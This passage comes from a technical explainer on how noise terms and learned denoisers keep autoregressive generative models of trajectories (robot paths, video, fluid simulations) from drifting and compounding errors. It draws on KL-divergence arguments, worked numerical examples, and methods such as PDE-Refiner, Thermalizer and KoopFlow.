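Training both networks on this formula at once tended to get stuck. Shen and Cheng derived the best noise strength for a single step, σ_i² = Δ·(u_i − d_i/Δ)², and substituted it into the formula. The velocity network then minimises ½ Σ_i log((u_i − d_i/Δ)² + δ), where δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The noise network learns to predict this best σ_i², which measures how much of each displacement the velocity network missed.

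The logarithm changes what the velocity network learns where paths fork. If half the recorded paths move sideways at velocity +1 and half at −1, the squared error is smallest at the average, 0. With δ = 0.001, the value Shen and Cheng used to score their video models, the logarithmic loss is about 0 at the average and about −1.4 at either branch. The network can therefore learn the velocity of one branch, and then only the noise can move a path to the other.

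### Removing parts of the model

At high density, Shen and Cheng also ran their model with some parts removed. With the velocity alone, the paths followed the general direction but, as expected, did not branch. *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) points out that an ordinary differential equation with a smooth velocity has only one solution from each starting point, so it cannot send one point to two places.

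In the experiment that supports adding noise, the noise term alone made the paths branch, but they missed the fork. They reached the fork and split correctly only when the model also had a denoiser, a network whose output points from unlikely states towards likely ones.

We can learn little about the noise term from the team's other experiments. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, their model succeeded in 97 per cent of trials and Diffusion Policy in 95 per cent. But the two used different networks, and both executed eight actions at a time.

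In video prediction, the team separately removed the denoiser and noise injection. Noise injection shifts the training inputs by small random amounts, so that the network also trains on states near the recorded ones. Without it, all four quality measures worsened on both video datasets. Without the denoiser, all four worsened on videos of colliding objects, but three of the four improved on videos of people moving. Neither comparison removed the noise term, which acts during the rollout.

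### A choice redrawn at every step

Something other than covariate shift could have started the failures of DDIM and Rectified Flow. The following explanation relies on arithmetic, and Shen and Cheng did not test it.

Suppose each branch moves away from the middle at speed v = 1, and the network can't identify a state's branch until the state is 0.1 from the middle. A path that stays on one branch passes through this zone in time τ = 0.1, the ambiguous period. But a sampler makes a new random draw at each step, so while the state is ambiguous, it may go left at one step and right at the next.

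These choices form a random walk with τ/Δ steps of length vΔ. Its typical distance from the middle after the ambiguous period is vΔ·√(τ/Δ) = v√(τΔ), which goes to zero as Δ does. A noise term moves the state by σ√Δ per step, so over the same period it typically moves the state σ√Δ·√(τ/Δ) = σ√τ, which does not depend on Δ. The table uses σ = 0.5.

| Δ | Steps in the ambiguous period | Fresh choice at every step | Noise term |
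|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

One long step takes the sampler out of the ambiguous zone, but short steps to the left and right mostly cancel. A random walk with steps of 0.001 needs 10,000 steps on average to get 0.1 away from the middle, so the sampler leaves the zone after an average time of 10 instead of 0.1. Until then, it continues straight between the branches, where there is no training data, so the averaging causes covariate shift. The calculation assumes even odds of moving left or right throughout the zone. A sampler that slightly favours the branch it is already on would leave sooner.

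Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved the same averaging effect. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, show that if a program sometimes tries a random action, its trajectories approach those of an ordinary differential equation with the average velocity as Δ shrinks, so the exploration disappears. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence to averaged dynamics for controllers that redraw their action at each point of a time grid. For continuous actions, Tallec and colleagues use noise z that follows dz = −κz dt + σ dW, which stays roughly constant for a time of about 1/κ, however short the steps are.

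A small experiment on the Y-shaped paths could test this explanation. DDIM and Rectified Flow are deterministic once their starting noise is fixed. If a rollout used the same starting noise at every step, the sampler would probably keep choosing the same branch, and the failure at high density should disappear. The failure could also come from an error floor, because a sampler that starts from pure noise has to reproduce a displacement ten times smaller at the high density. If so, it would also appear on a straight path with no fork.

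Memory could help too, because the last two states together show which way a path is moving. Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Flow Matching with Applications to Clinical Time Series Modeling*, trained a model on three oscillations that start at the same point, die out at different speeds and cross each other. Without past observations, the model's three predictions overlapped. With three past observations, they almost matched the true curves. This experiment tested fitting three known curves, not generating new ones. A model that sees past states may also learn to copy its last action, as the braking car does.

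### The noise that a model learns from smooth paths

The comparison in the table assumes that σ stays at 0.5 as Δ shrinks. But the Y-shaped paths contain no noise, so we should not expect Shen and Cheng's training rule to produce a constant σ.

If the velocity network predicts the average sideways speed of 0 at the fork, its error is v, and the rule gives σ² = Δ·v², or σ = v√Δ. With v = 1, σ falls from 0.32 at Δ = 0.1 to 0.03 at Δ = 0.001. The noise in one step is σ√Δ = vΔ, the same length as the sampler's random step, so the total movement is again v√(τΔ). If the network predicts the velocity of one branch instead, σ is v√(2Δ), which also shrinks in proportion to √Δ.

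A perfectly trained version of the model should therefore have the same problem as the samplers. The trained networks may have kept more noise than a perfectly trained version would, because the noise network also absorbs the velocity network's mistakes. The pictures of the learned noise don't show whether this happened, since Shen and Cheng rescaled them for clarity. The denoiser may also explain the model's success. Between the two branches, it should point towards the nearer one, so it would amplify even a tiny random offset until the sample followed one branch. This would fit the result that only the full model worked, but it also means that the experiment is weak evidence that noise alone is a remedy. The stronger case for noise comes from probability theory, and it applies to processes that really are noisy.

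### One-step errors add up over a trajectory

The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Each trajectory from the real process has a ratio of its probability under that process to its probability under the model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over real trajectories. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

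When each state depends only on the one before, the probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL(real trajectories ‖ generated trajectories) = Σ_n E[ KL(p(· | x_n) ‖ m(· | x_n)) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, where p is the true distribution of the next state, m is the model's, and E is an average over real states x_n. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2026) use it in *Generating solution paths of Markovian stochastic differential equations using diffusion models* to analyse a model that generates a path one increment at a time.

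Each term on the right-hand side is a one-step error on real data, not on the model's own states, and the total is their sum, with no growth factor. If the next state also depends on earlier states, the rule still holds when the model receives all of them.

With noise, the one-step divergence is easy to calculate. Suppose the real process and the model have the same noise strength σ, while their velocities differ by e. From the same current state, their next states have normal distributions with the same variance, σ²Δ, and means that are eΔ apart. The divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

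(eΔ)²/(2σ²Δ) = Δ·e²/(2σ²)

Over T/Δ steps, this adds up to

T·e²/(2σ²)

The time step has cancelled out. This is a consequence of Girsanov's theorem, which compares two stochastic differential equations with the same noise but different velocities. *Discrete vs. Continuous Trade-offs for Generative Models* (Korrapati, Baranwal and Shah, 2024) derives the discrete version by multiplying the normal densities along a path. If the velocity error varies, e² becomes the average squared error over real states and times.

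With a velocity error of 0.1, a duration of T = 10 and σ = 0.5, the divergence is 10·0.01/(2·0.25) = 0.2. The total is the same for a step size of Δ = 0.1, where 100 steps each contribute 0.002, and for Δ = 0.001, where 10,000 steps each contribute 0.00002. Reducing σ to 0.05 raises the divergence to 20.

A divergence of 0.2 still gives a useful guarantee. If real trajectories never do something, such as leave the lane, the probability that a generated one does it is at most 1 − exp(−KL), which is 18 per cent here. At a divergence of 20 the limit is almost 100 per cent and therefore useless, but the generated paths may still be acceptable. For example, a constant velocity error of 0.1 puts a path 1 unit off course after ten seconds if nothing pulls it back, while noise with σ = 0.05 spreads real paths by only 0.16. The two sets of paths are easy to tell apart, but an error of 1 unit may not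 matter for the task.

Without noise, the real process has exactly one possible next state. A model with any velocity error, however small, gives that state probability zero, so the divergence is infinite.

*Stochastic Interpolants* proves a similar result about the distribution of final states rather than whole paths. For two ordinary differential equations, a small velocity error does not guarantee a small divergence, because the divergence also depends on how steeply the two densities change. Adding the same noise to both equations introduces a negative term, and the divergence is then at most the time integral of the mean squared velocity error, divided by 2σ². The paper works in pseudo-time, but the proof applies to any two such equations.

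### Why errors no longer compound

A model with a velocity error of 0.1 moves a path 0.0001 too far in a step of 0.001. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves real paths by about 0.016 in the same step, roughly 160 times as much. The model's error therefore takes it to a state that real paths also visit, so the training data cover it. If the dynamics amplify small displacements, they also amplify those caused by noise, and the real paths spread out too. This is why the formula, unlike the earlier one for the total error, has no growth rate L.

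Noise also makes a bad response to displaced states visible in testing. The earlier network pushed displaced states 1 per cent further out at every step of 0.001 seconds. On the lane, where noise spreads the recorded offsets by about 1 mm, this fault produces a velocity error of about 10 mm per second. Since σ is 1 there, the divergence over one second is about 50, which would be noticeable in the log loss on recorded pairs. This agrees with the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues that recordings spread out in every direction prevent compounding error.

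The chain rule also explains the connection with the log-loss theorem in imitation learning. The model's expected log loss, summed over a trajectory, exceeds that of the true process by the KL divergence between their distributions over whole trajectories. Minimising the log loss on recorded pairs therefore minimises this divergence. With noise, a learner only has to approximate a probability density instead of matching each action exactly.

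The divergence also bounds the extra cost. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.32 for a divergence of 0.2. If the cost is at most 1 per second, the extra cost over ten seconds is at most 3.2, whether the step Δ is 0.1 or 0.001. By contrast, the εT²/Δ bound grows as the step shrinks if the error rate is fixed.

For a constant velocity, the noise strength σ does not affect the divergence, as long as it is above zero. After S seconds of recording, the error in the estimated velocity is σ/√S, which gives a divergence of T/(2S) over a rollout of T seconds. More noise makes the velocity harder to learn, but it reduces the effect of errors on the divergence by the same factor, so σ cancels out. With 100 seconds of recordings and a ten-second rollout, the divergence is 0.05.

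### Error floors and the wrong amount of noise

The time step cancels out only if the velocity error stays the same when Δ changes. If the error per step has a floor ε₀, the velocity error is e = ε₀/Δ and the divergence becomes Tε₀²/(2σ²Δ²). Take ε₀ = 0.0001, σ = 0.5 and T = 10. At Δ = 0.001 the velocity error is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.2. At Δ = 0.0001 the velocity error is 1 and the divergence is 20. Noise stops errors from compounding but does not improve the network's limited precision.

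Gao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a model without an explicit noise term, in which a diffusion model draws each increment of the path. Each draw adds error from the imperfect network, from starting with an approximate noise distribution and from taking a limited number of denoising steps. The bound on the network error in each draw does not shrink with Δ, so the total bound grows with the number of time steps, though the true error may grow more slowly.

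Their experiments show that a sampler can work well with many steps if the data are noisy. After training on 100 real paths of the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross process, a standard model of interest rates, they generated new paths with 50 steps of 0.01. The divergence was 0.09 for their sampler and 0.70 for an earlier neural stochastic differential equation. They describe that earlier model, which was not Shen and Cheng's, as unstable in training. When the data are noisy, a good sampler learns to draw random increments of the right size, proportional to √Δ, so an explicit noise term is not essential. The averaging problem arises at the fork because the random choice there is of direction, and the steps are proportional to Δ.

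The noise strength also has to be right. *SDE Matching* (Bartosh, Vetrov and Naesseth, 2025), which presents a method for training models with hidden states, states that the divergence is finite only if the two processes share the same noise term. *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same condition. This condition applies in continuous time. With finite steps, a noise strength that is wrong by a small fraction r adds about r² to the divergence per step and coordinate. An error of 1 per cent therefore adds about 0.0001 per step, which over ten seconds comes to 0.01 per coordinate at Δ = 0.1 and 1 at Δ = 0.001.

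The noise estimate can improve with shorter steps, so this need not be another floor. Estimating a constant σ from n increments gives a relative error of about 1/√(2n), so r² is about 1/(2n). If the training data consist of R recordings, each as long as the rollout, n is R times the number of steps, and the total over the rollout is about 1/(2R) at any Δ. Twenty recordings would add 0.025. A network that has to learn how σ varies between states would need more data, and rounding or poor training could still leave an error that does not shrink with Δ.

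### Data that contain no such noise

A robot arm or a car moves smoothly because its mass prevents its velocity from jumping. The formula requires noise that moves the state by σ√Δ in a short time Δ, so it does not apply directly to such motion.

An engineer can check for such noise by dividing the average squared displacement over one step by Δ. *Continuous-Time Trajectory Generation from Discrete Observations with Stochasticity* (Shang, Liu and Zhu, 2026) estimates noise strength with the same formula. The table shows the result for three invented recordings: a smooth movement at 1 mm per second, a random walk with σ = 0.5, and a stationary pen filmed by a camera with an error of 0.1 mm.

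| Recording | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth movement | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Random walk | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Camera error | 0.2 | 20 |

At Δ = 0.1 all three look similar. Only the random walk keeps its value as the step shrinks, and it is the only one for which the formula holds at every Δ. A model with a noise term, trained on the camera's recordings, would learn strong noise that the pen's movement does not have.

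Real systems can also have noise in some coordinates but not in others. Shang and colleagues simulate a double pendulum in which random pushes act only on the accelerations. The two angles have no noise and change smoothly at the current speeds. If a model gets the rate of change of an angle slightly wrong, the divergence grows without limit as Δ shrinks. The model can avoid this by computing each angle from its speed and learning only the accelerations.

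Under this theory, adding noise only to the model does not help with smooth data, because the model and the data then have different noise strengths and the divergence is still infinite. An engineer could add noise to the recordings as well, but the guarantee would then apply to the noisy recordings, not the original movement.

### Rough paths and extra spread

Added noise also makes the paths jagged. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.001, the noise gives a path an apparent sideways speed of σ/√Δ, or about 16 units per second, in a random direction at each step. By comparison, the branches of the Y move sideways at a speed of 1. A robot following such a path would shake, and a video generated this way would flicker.

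The noise also spreads the paths. If nothing pulls them back, they end up about σ√T from where they should be, which is 1.6 after ten seconds with σ = 0.5. On the lane, the draughtsman's pull towards the centre keeps the spread constant, but the recorded movement already includes this balance between pull and noise. Doubling the noise strength without changing the pull would double the spread, and many paths would leave the part of the lane that the recordings cover, which is the covariate shift the noise was supposed to prevent.

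Too little noise is also wrong if the real process is noisy. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, point out that a model trained with squared error to predict a single next value generates sequences that vary too little. In the lane example, such a model would steer towards the centre line and stay there, without the draughtsman's wobble.

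Shang and colleagues remove the noise without losing the spread. They learn a velocity for an ordinary differential equation whose states have the same distribution at each moment as those of the noisy process. If σ is constant, this velocity is

v = u − ½σ²·∇log ρ

where ρ is the density of states at that moment and ∇log ρ points towards more likely states. The second part pushes paths away from likely states, which replaces the spreading effect of the noise.

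On the lane, this velocity has no sideways component, because the draughtsman's pull towards the centre and the outward push cancel. Each generated path therefore runs parallel to the centre line at its starting offset. The offsets are distributed correctly at any moment, but no path looks like the draughtsman's, since it never wobbles or returns. This may be enough to forecast where the pen will be at a given time, but it is no use for questions about whole paths, such as how often the pen crosses the centre line.

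Shang and colleagues prove that their velocity error is at most about c₁Δ + c₂/√(NΔ), where N is the number of recorded trajectories. For a fixed N, this bound is U-shaped in Δ. But in their test on a simple noisy process, the error kept falling roughly in proportion to Δ as Δ shrank, with no rise at short steps in the range they tried. The bound applies to the velocity, and they do not derive a guarantee from it for trajectories from the learned model.

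The same formula works in the other direction, to add noise to a smooth model without spreading out its states. Adding ½σ²·∇log ρ to the velocity pulls states towards likely ones, which offsets the spreading. Shen and Cheng's denoiser supplies such a pull, and they suggest the factor ½σ² as one option in their appendix. The pull keeps the distribution correct at each moment, but the noise still makes the paths rough.

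The pull has to be learned, so it brings errors of its own, and *Stochastic Interpolants* works out how much noise is best. Let A be the velocity's excess loss, meaning the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let B be the excess loss of the network that learns ∇log ρ. For a process that lasts one unit of pseudo-time, the divergence at the end is at most

A/σ² + σ²·B/4

With A = 0.01 and B = 0.04, the bound is lowest at σ = 1.

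| σ | From the velocity | From the pull | Bound on the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

Errors in the velocity dominate when there is little noise, and errors in the pull dominate when there is a lot. The best σ² is 2√(A/B), so a more accurate pull allows more noise. If the pull is inaccurate, it is best to add almost no noise.

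## Learned denoisers that pull a trajectory back to the data

The recordings used to train the dynamics model can also train a denoiser to pull a trajectory towards likely states. The denoiser needs only individual states, in any order.

### Training a denoiser

Training repeats three operations:

1. Pick a recorded state x.
2. Add noise to get y = x + νε, where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution and the noise level ν sets its size.
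3. Feed y to the network and adjust the weights so that its output D(y) moves closer to x in squared distance.

Many real states could have produced the same y. The output with the lowest average error is therefore the mean of those states, each weighted by its probability given y.

The score of a density p is ∇log p, which points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. Tweedie's formula connects it to the denoiser:

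∇log p_ν(y) = (D(y) − y)/ν²

Here p_ν is the density of the noisy states. The formula follows from writing p_ν(y) as an average, over all real states x, of the normal density centred on x. The gradient of that normal density at y is the density times (x − y)/ν². Averaging these gradients over x and dividing by p_ν(y) gives the mean of (x − y)/ν² over the real states that could have produced y, which is (D(y) − y)/ν².

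Suppose the recorded offsets from the centre of a lane have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 0.1. The best denoiser for added noise of standard deviation ν is D(y) = y·s²/(s² + ν²). At ν = 0.05 it turns an offset of 0.2 into 0.16, so the estimated score, (D(y) − y)/ν², is −16. The score of the noise-free distribution at 0.2 is −0.2/s² = −20. A smaller ν brings the estimate closer to −20 but also magnifies the network's errors. At ν = 0.001 the denoiser should move y by only 0.00002, so an output error of 0.00001 changes the score by 10.

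The score can be computed from a trained flow-matching model. If the network's output is u for an input y that mixes a share r of data with 1 − r of noise, the score is (r·u − y)/(1 − r). Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Walking the Score Manifold* and note that it is undefined for clean data, where 1 − r is zero, so they move a clean state slightly towards noise before computing the score.

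### The pull and the noise together

Consider paths that run through a straight tube. At any moment their offsets from the centre line have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, which is the width of the tube. The score at offset x is −x/s². A learned model follows the tube but has a constant sideways velocity error e. Adding σ²/2 times the score, together with noise of strength σ, gives

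dx = (e − λx) dt + σ dW, with λ = σ²/(2s²)

The added terms produce contraction, since two paths that receive the same noise approach each other at the rate λ. The variance settles at σ²/(2λ), which equals s² for any σ. The error e pushes the average offset to e/λ, where the pull balances it, instead of adding up to eT.

The table takes s = 0.1, e = 0.05 and T = 10, and starts with paths that fill the tube correctly.

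| Added to the model | σ | Average offset after 10 s | Spread after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Noise only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Noise only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Denoiser only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| Denoiser only | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The noise alone spreads the paths far outside the tube, much as Shen and Cheng's noise-only paths missed the fork. The denoiser alone removes the error but also collapses the tube, so every path ends on the same line. With both, the tube keeps its width. At σ = 0.5, the rate λ is 12.5 per second and the remaining offset is 1/25 of the tube's width. At σ = 0.1, the rate is 0.5 per second and the offset is as large as the width.

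A larger σ looks better in the table because the table omits the roughness that noise adds to each path. At σ = 0.5, a path loses half its offset in 0.06 seconds and a random offset takes its place, even if the real paths keep their offsets for several seconds.

The pull also limits the time step Δ. A simple solver multiplies the offset by 1 − λΔ at each step, so with λ = 12.5 and Δ = 0.2 the offset changes sign and grows by half each time. Shorter steps avoid this, but with an error floor of 0.0005 per step, the final offset rises from 0.004 at Δ = 0.01 to 0.4 at Δ = 0.0001. Keeping the final offset constant as Δ shrinks would require σ² to grow as 1/Δ.

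### Why noisy sampling forgets early errors

A diffusion model that adds fresh noise at each denoising step combines the same two ingredients inside a single draw. Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *On Forgetting and Stability of Score-based Generative models*, prove that such a sampler discounts its early mistakes. For N denoising steps, their bound on the final error has the form

ρ^N · (starting error) + Σ_k ρ^(N−k) · (error made in step k)

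with ρ between 0 and 1. The proof needs two properties. Far from the data, the score must point back towards the centre, which stops samples from escaping. Near the centre, the noise must give samples from different starting points some chance of landing in the same place.

For normally distributed data, Strasman and colleagues also give the exact contraction. In the tube, the gap between two noisy draws is multiplied by s²/(s² + ν²) as the noise level falls from ν to zero. A similar calculation for a deterministic sampler gives the square root of this factor. The table shows how much of an error of 0.1 remains.

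| Noise level when the error occurs | Left by the noisy sampler | Left by the deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.0995 |

The deterministic sampler shrinks an error only as fast as the whole distribution narrows. At ν = 1 the noisy data have a spread of about 1, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the spread. By the end of sampling the error has shrunk to 0.01, which is still a tenth of the tube's width, whereas the noisy sampler reduces it to a hundredth of the width.

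Strasman and colleagues tested the effect with an image generator pretrained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They disturbed the denoiser at one step, generated 50,000 images and measured their distance from real images using FID, a standard score where lower is better. A disturbance at step 0 gave an FID of 13.3, and one at step 50 gave 13.1. The score was still 16.4 at step 80, but it reached 153 at step 90 and 304 at step 95. The experiment shows the pattern more clearly than the theorem does because, as the team acknowledges, the theorem's constants are conservative.

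In a rollout, this forgetting applies only to errors made within one draw. Errors from the last denoising steps stay in the output and enter the next input, and nothing removes them unless the model adds noise to that state and denoises it again.

### Refining each new state

In 2023, Lippe, Veeling and colleagues introduced *PDE-Refiner*, an early method of this kind for networks that simulate physical equations. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) describes the procedure. A network first predicts the next state from the current one. The program adds a little noise to this prediction, and the same network estimates the noise from the noisy prediction and the current state. The program then subtracts the estimate and repeats the cycle with less noise.

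The cycle recovers small details that ordinary training misses. If a flow has swirls of size 1 and ripples of size 0.001, a network that leaves out the ripples adds only a millionth to its squared error. When the added noise is also 0.001, the swirls remain visible, and the network can lower its loss only by separating the ripples from the noise. The noise level therefore matters, and *Benchmarking Autoregressive Conditional Diffusion Models for Turbulent Flow Simulation* (2023), which re-implemented the method, cites the original team's advice to use about four refinement steps and a smallest noise variance of around one millionth.

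PDE-Refiner's gain was moderate, with rollouts that stay accurate up to 30 per cent longer, as Lippe and colleagues report in their slides, *Modeling Accurate Long Rollouts with Temporal Neural PDE Solvers*. A newer diffusion method, *DiffusionRollout* (2026), had lower errors in long rollouts. PDE-Refiner also treats the current state as correct, so if that state has already drifted, it produces a sharp continuation of a wrong state.

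### Returning a drifted state to the data

Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025) correct the drifted state itself in *Thermalizer*. They point out that the chain rule for the KL divergence also holds in the other direction, from generated trajectories to real ones, where it averages the one-step error over the states the model reaches.

The method uses two separately trained networks. The first, the emulator, predicts the next state. The second is a diffusion model of single states from a system whose long-run statistics do not change, with an extra output that estimates how much noise a state seems to contain. The program checks this estimate after each emulator step. If it exceeds a threshold, the program adds noise of the estimated size and then denoises the state down to a second, lower threshold.

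The tube example shows why this can work. Suppose drift has moved all the paths sideways by 0.3, three times the tube's width, giving a KL divergence of 4.5 from the real paths. Adding noise of size 0.3 and then denoising fully reduces the average offset to 0.03 and the divergence to 0.045. Pedersen and colleagues prove that, with the best noise level and an accurate denoiser, the correction never moves the distribution of states further from the real one.

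The method was tested on two turbulent flows. In the first, a flow continually stirred by a wave-shaped force, the emulator's errors became visible after about 3,500 steps and its trajectory had diverged completely by 5,000, even though it had been trained on four-step rollouts. With the correction, every trajectory stayed stable for 10,000 steps, and further runs reached 100,000. In the second, a two-layer model of a rotating fluid such as the ocean, one emulator needed only about 140 denoising steps in total over 10,000 time steps. The corrected flows changed over time at the normal pace. After 100,000 steps, however, the two-layer flows had consistently less kinetic energy than the real simulation, so the correction prevented the blow-up but did not remove all the drift.

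### Finding the right noise level

A correction with the wrong noise level does too little or too much. If the assumed noise level is 0.05 for the shifted paths in the tube, the offset falls only from 0.3 to 0.24. If it is 0.3 for a healthy path, the path keeps a tenth of its offset and a random offset replaces the rest, so the path jumps. Pedersen and colleagues had to search for both thresholds by brute force, separately for each pair of emulator and diffusion model.

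Real errors also differ from random noise. Suppose a video model makes every pixel of a million-pixel frame 0.05 too bright. Independent noise of size 0.05 on each pixel would change the average brightness by only about 0.00005, so a denoiser's training data almost never includes such a shift. Because the frame looks like a clean picture of a brighter scene, the denoiser may leave the error in place. Pedersen and colleagues name as their main limitation the assumption that errors are normally distributed with no preferred direction.

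Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Neural Emulation of Spatiotemporal Physical Dynamics through Denoising Koopman Latent Dynamics*, train the corrector on the model's actual errors instead. Their method, KoopFlow, compresses the state into a short vector z and moves it forward with a matrix A:

z(t + τ) = exp(τA) · z(t)

A single matrix can jump any distance τ at once, but real dynamics are rarely linear, so the error grows with τ. For each recorded target, the team applied the matrix to several earlier recorded states and collected the different wrong predictions. A second network learned to carry these predictions back to the target through a series of small denoising steps. In use, KoopFlow alternates a jump with a correction of 50 denoising steps, and starts the next jump from the corrected vector.

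With the same matrix, the correction cut the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.025. Beyond the time range of the training data, KoopFlow had a lower error than seven other methods on all four test systems. Its margin over the next-best method was 52 per cent for a fluid and 10 per cent for reacting chemicals. Within the training range, it came second on two of the systems.

More frequent corrections did not always reduce the error. Over one fixed forecast, Wu and colleagues measured an error of 0.541 with one jump, 0.181 with three, 0.192 with five and 0.167 with seven. Shorter jumps leave less to correct, but each correction adds its own error. The corrector has also trained only on jumps from recorded states, while in a rollout every jump after the first starts from a corrected state, so a milder form of the covariate shift remains.

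### How much of the last state to use

In *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026) use the noise level to trade accuracy over one step against stability over many. Their network can receive the previous state at any noise level. With no noise, it predicts the next state as accurately as it can, but it also passes on every error in the previous one. With very strong noise, its output no longer depends on the previous state and could be any plausible state, so the states in a rollout would be unrelated to each other.

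In the tube example, if the offset of each path is constant, the best prediction from an offset with noise ν multiplies it by s²/(s² + ν²), which is 0.8 at ν = 0.05 and 0.5 at ν = 0.1. Each step shrinks old errors by this factor, but it also shrinks the path's true offset. A noisy camera creates a spurious pull in a model of the pen's movement in the same way.

Their self-refining surrogate chooses the noise levels anew at each step:

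1. A fast network predicts the next state from the previous one.
2. The self-refining network takes both states as input and estimates a noise level for each.
3. The program adds noise of those sizes.
4. The network denoises the previous state first, and then the next state with the cleaned previous state as input.

The method has no thresholds to tune. On the stirred flow, it stayed stable for 15,000 steps, while the fast network alone diverged. Its long-run energy was about as realistic as that of *Thermalizer*, whose correction ignores the previous state, and its changes from step to step were more realistic. The comparison with *Thermalizer* is credible because Zanna and Bruna co-wrote that paper too.

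On the two-layer fluid, this time with jets, the method ran for 20,000 steps while the competing models failed. This is weaker evidence, because Liu and colleagues trained the competitors by their published procedures and acknowledge that further tuning might make them work. Their own method also needed a larger network before it worked. They judged long-run quality from plots of energy rather than a single measure, because researchers have not agreed on one.

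### Correction only across the path

Tauberschmidt and colleagues build the pull into the velocity network. They first use a pretrained score model to draw smooth, plausible paths between recorded states. They then train the velocity network at points on these paths and at points that they have displaced sideways. For a point with sideways displacement d, the target is

(velocity along the path) − λ·d

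The correction acts only across the path, so it doesn't change how fast the state moves along it, whereas a full score could. If a pen pauses at one spot, for example, the recordings contain many points there, and the component of the score along the path points towards them. This would pull back a state that has already passed the spot.

If the network's error across the path never exceeds ε, the displacement after time t is at most

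exp(−λt) · (starting displacement) + ε/λ

This is the tube result without the noise. It gives exponential stability relative to one path, but only while the state stays near that path. For a step of finite length h, the target is chosen so that the displacement shrinks by exactly exp(−λh). With λ = 12.5 and h = 0.2, a displacement falls to 8 per cent of its original size, whereas the simple solver would have made it grow.

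An ablation tested whether the networks learned to contract. A negative rate means that displacements shrink, and the target rate was −10 per second in a two-dimensional example and −1 in a simulated fluid.

| Training | Measured rate, 2D example | Measured rate, fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced points with corrected targets | −5.4 | −0.90 |
| Displaced points with uncorrected targets | 0.0 | 0.00 |
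| No displaced points | −0.2 | −0.13 |

Adding noise to the inputs without correcting the target gave no contraction and did slightly worse than training on clean inputs. The uncorrected target is the path's velocity, so the model learns to move a displaced state parallel to the path, like the lane model with a = 1. This result doesn't rule out every method that adds noise to its inputs. If the target were the recorded next position instead of the recorded velocity, the model would learn to return a displaced state to the path in one step.

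The fluid test used one simulated sequence and rollouts of 64 frames, so it supports the mechanism but gives little evidence about new situations. In a more extensive test on chemical patterns, where the model sees only one of two chemicals, Tauberschmidt and colleagues compared sets of generated futures with sets of real ones. A score of 1 means the generated and real sets are as far apart as two real sets are from each other. The model scored 0.98 at 64 frames, the length of its training sequences, and 0.75 at 256.

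### Plausible but wrong

A denoiser moves a state to a likely position, which may not be the correct one for that trajectory. Suppose there are two lanes of width 0.1, centred at −0.3 and +0.3, and a path that belongs in the left lane drifts to +0.05. The score there points right, so the denoiser moves the path to the centre of the wrong lane, and its error grows from 0.35 to 0.6.

The added noise can also move a path from one lane to the other. With the full score, this takes about 12 seconds on average in this example at σ = 0.5, and nearly five minutes at σ = 0.1. The strong pull that almost eliminated the velocity error in a single tube would therefore mix up the lanes within an ordinary rollout.

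One solution is to condition the denoiser on the path the trajectory is following. Tauberschmidt and colleagues use a two-dimensional example in which an inner and an outer arc join each pair of neighbouring corners of a square, giving 16 possible loops. Their model draws one random code per trajectory to select the loop. When they removed the code, states still moved towards the arcs but no longer towards one particular loop. The self-refining surrogate uses the previous state for a similar purpose, which works as long as that state is on the right path.

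The objection matters less for some uses. In the *Thermalizer* experiments, the corrected flow soon resembled the reference simulation no more than an unrelated flow would. Chaos makes that unavoidable, and a climate model needs accurate statistics more than it needs to predict the storm on a given day. The objection still matters for a robot that has to turn left at a fork, because the robot needs to follow the right path.

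### The cost of extra network calls

Denoising takes additional passes through a network. In one test by Lippe and colleagues, the plain network took 4 seconds and PDE-Refiner took 16, because three refinements mean four passes per step. This fourfold increase is small compared with the 31 minutes the classical solver took, but a hybrid of a solver and a network took only 20 seconds.

Correcting a trajectory only when necessary avoids most of the denoising, but checking whether a correction is needed still takes compute. *Thermalizer* estimates the noise level at every step, which takes 60 per cent as much compute as an emulator step. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method and Thermalizer each use about a hundredth of the compute needed to generate every state with a diffusion model. Their network could in principle generate states without a fast predictor, but it needs so many denoising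 steps that they used it only for refinement. KoopFlow reduces the compute for its 50 denoising steps by working on a short vector, and it ran 1.4 and 9.5 times faster than two other generative methods on a 64 × 64 grid.

Once trained, the velocity network of Tauberschmidt and colleagues needs no separate denoiser, because its output already includes the correction toward the data. The extra work happens during training, which requires a score model and a second network that produces the paths.

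### Policies that learn to contract

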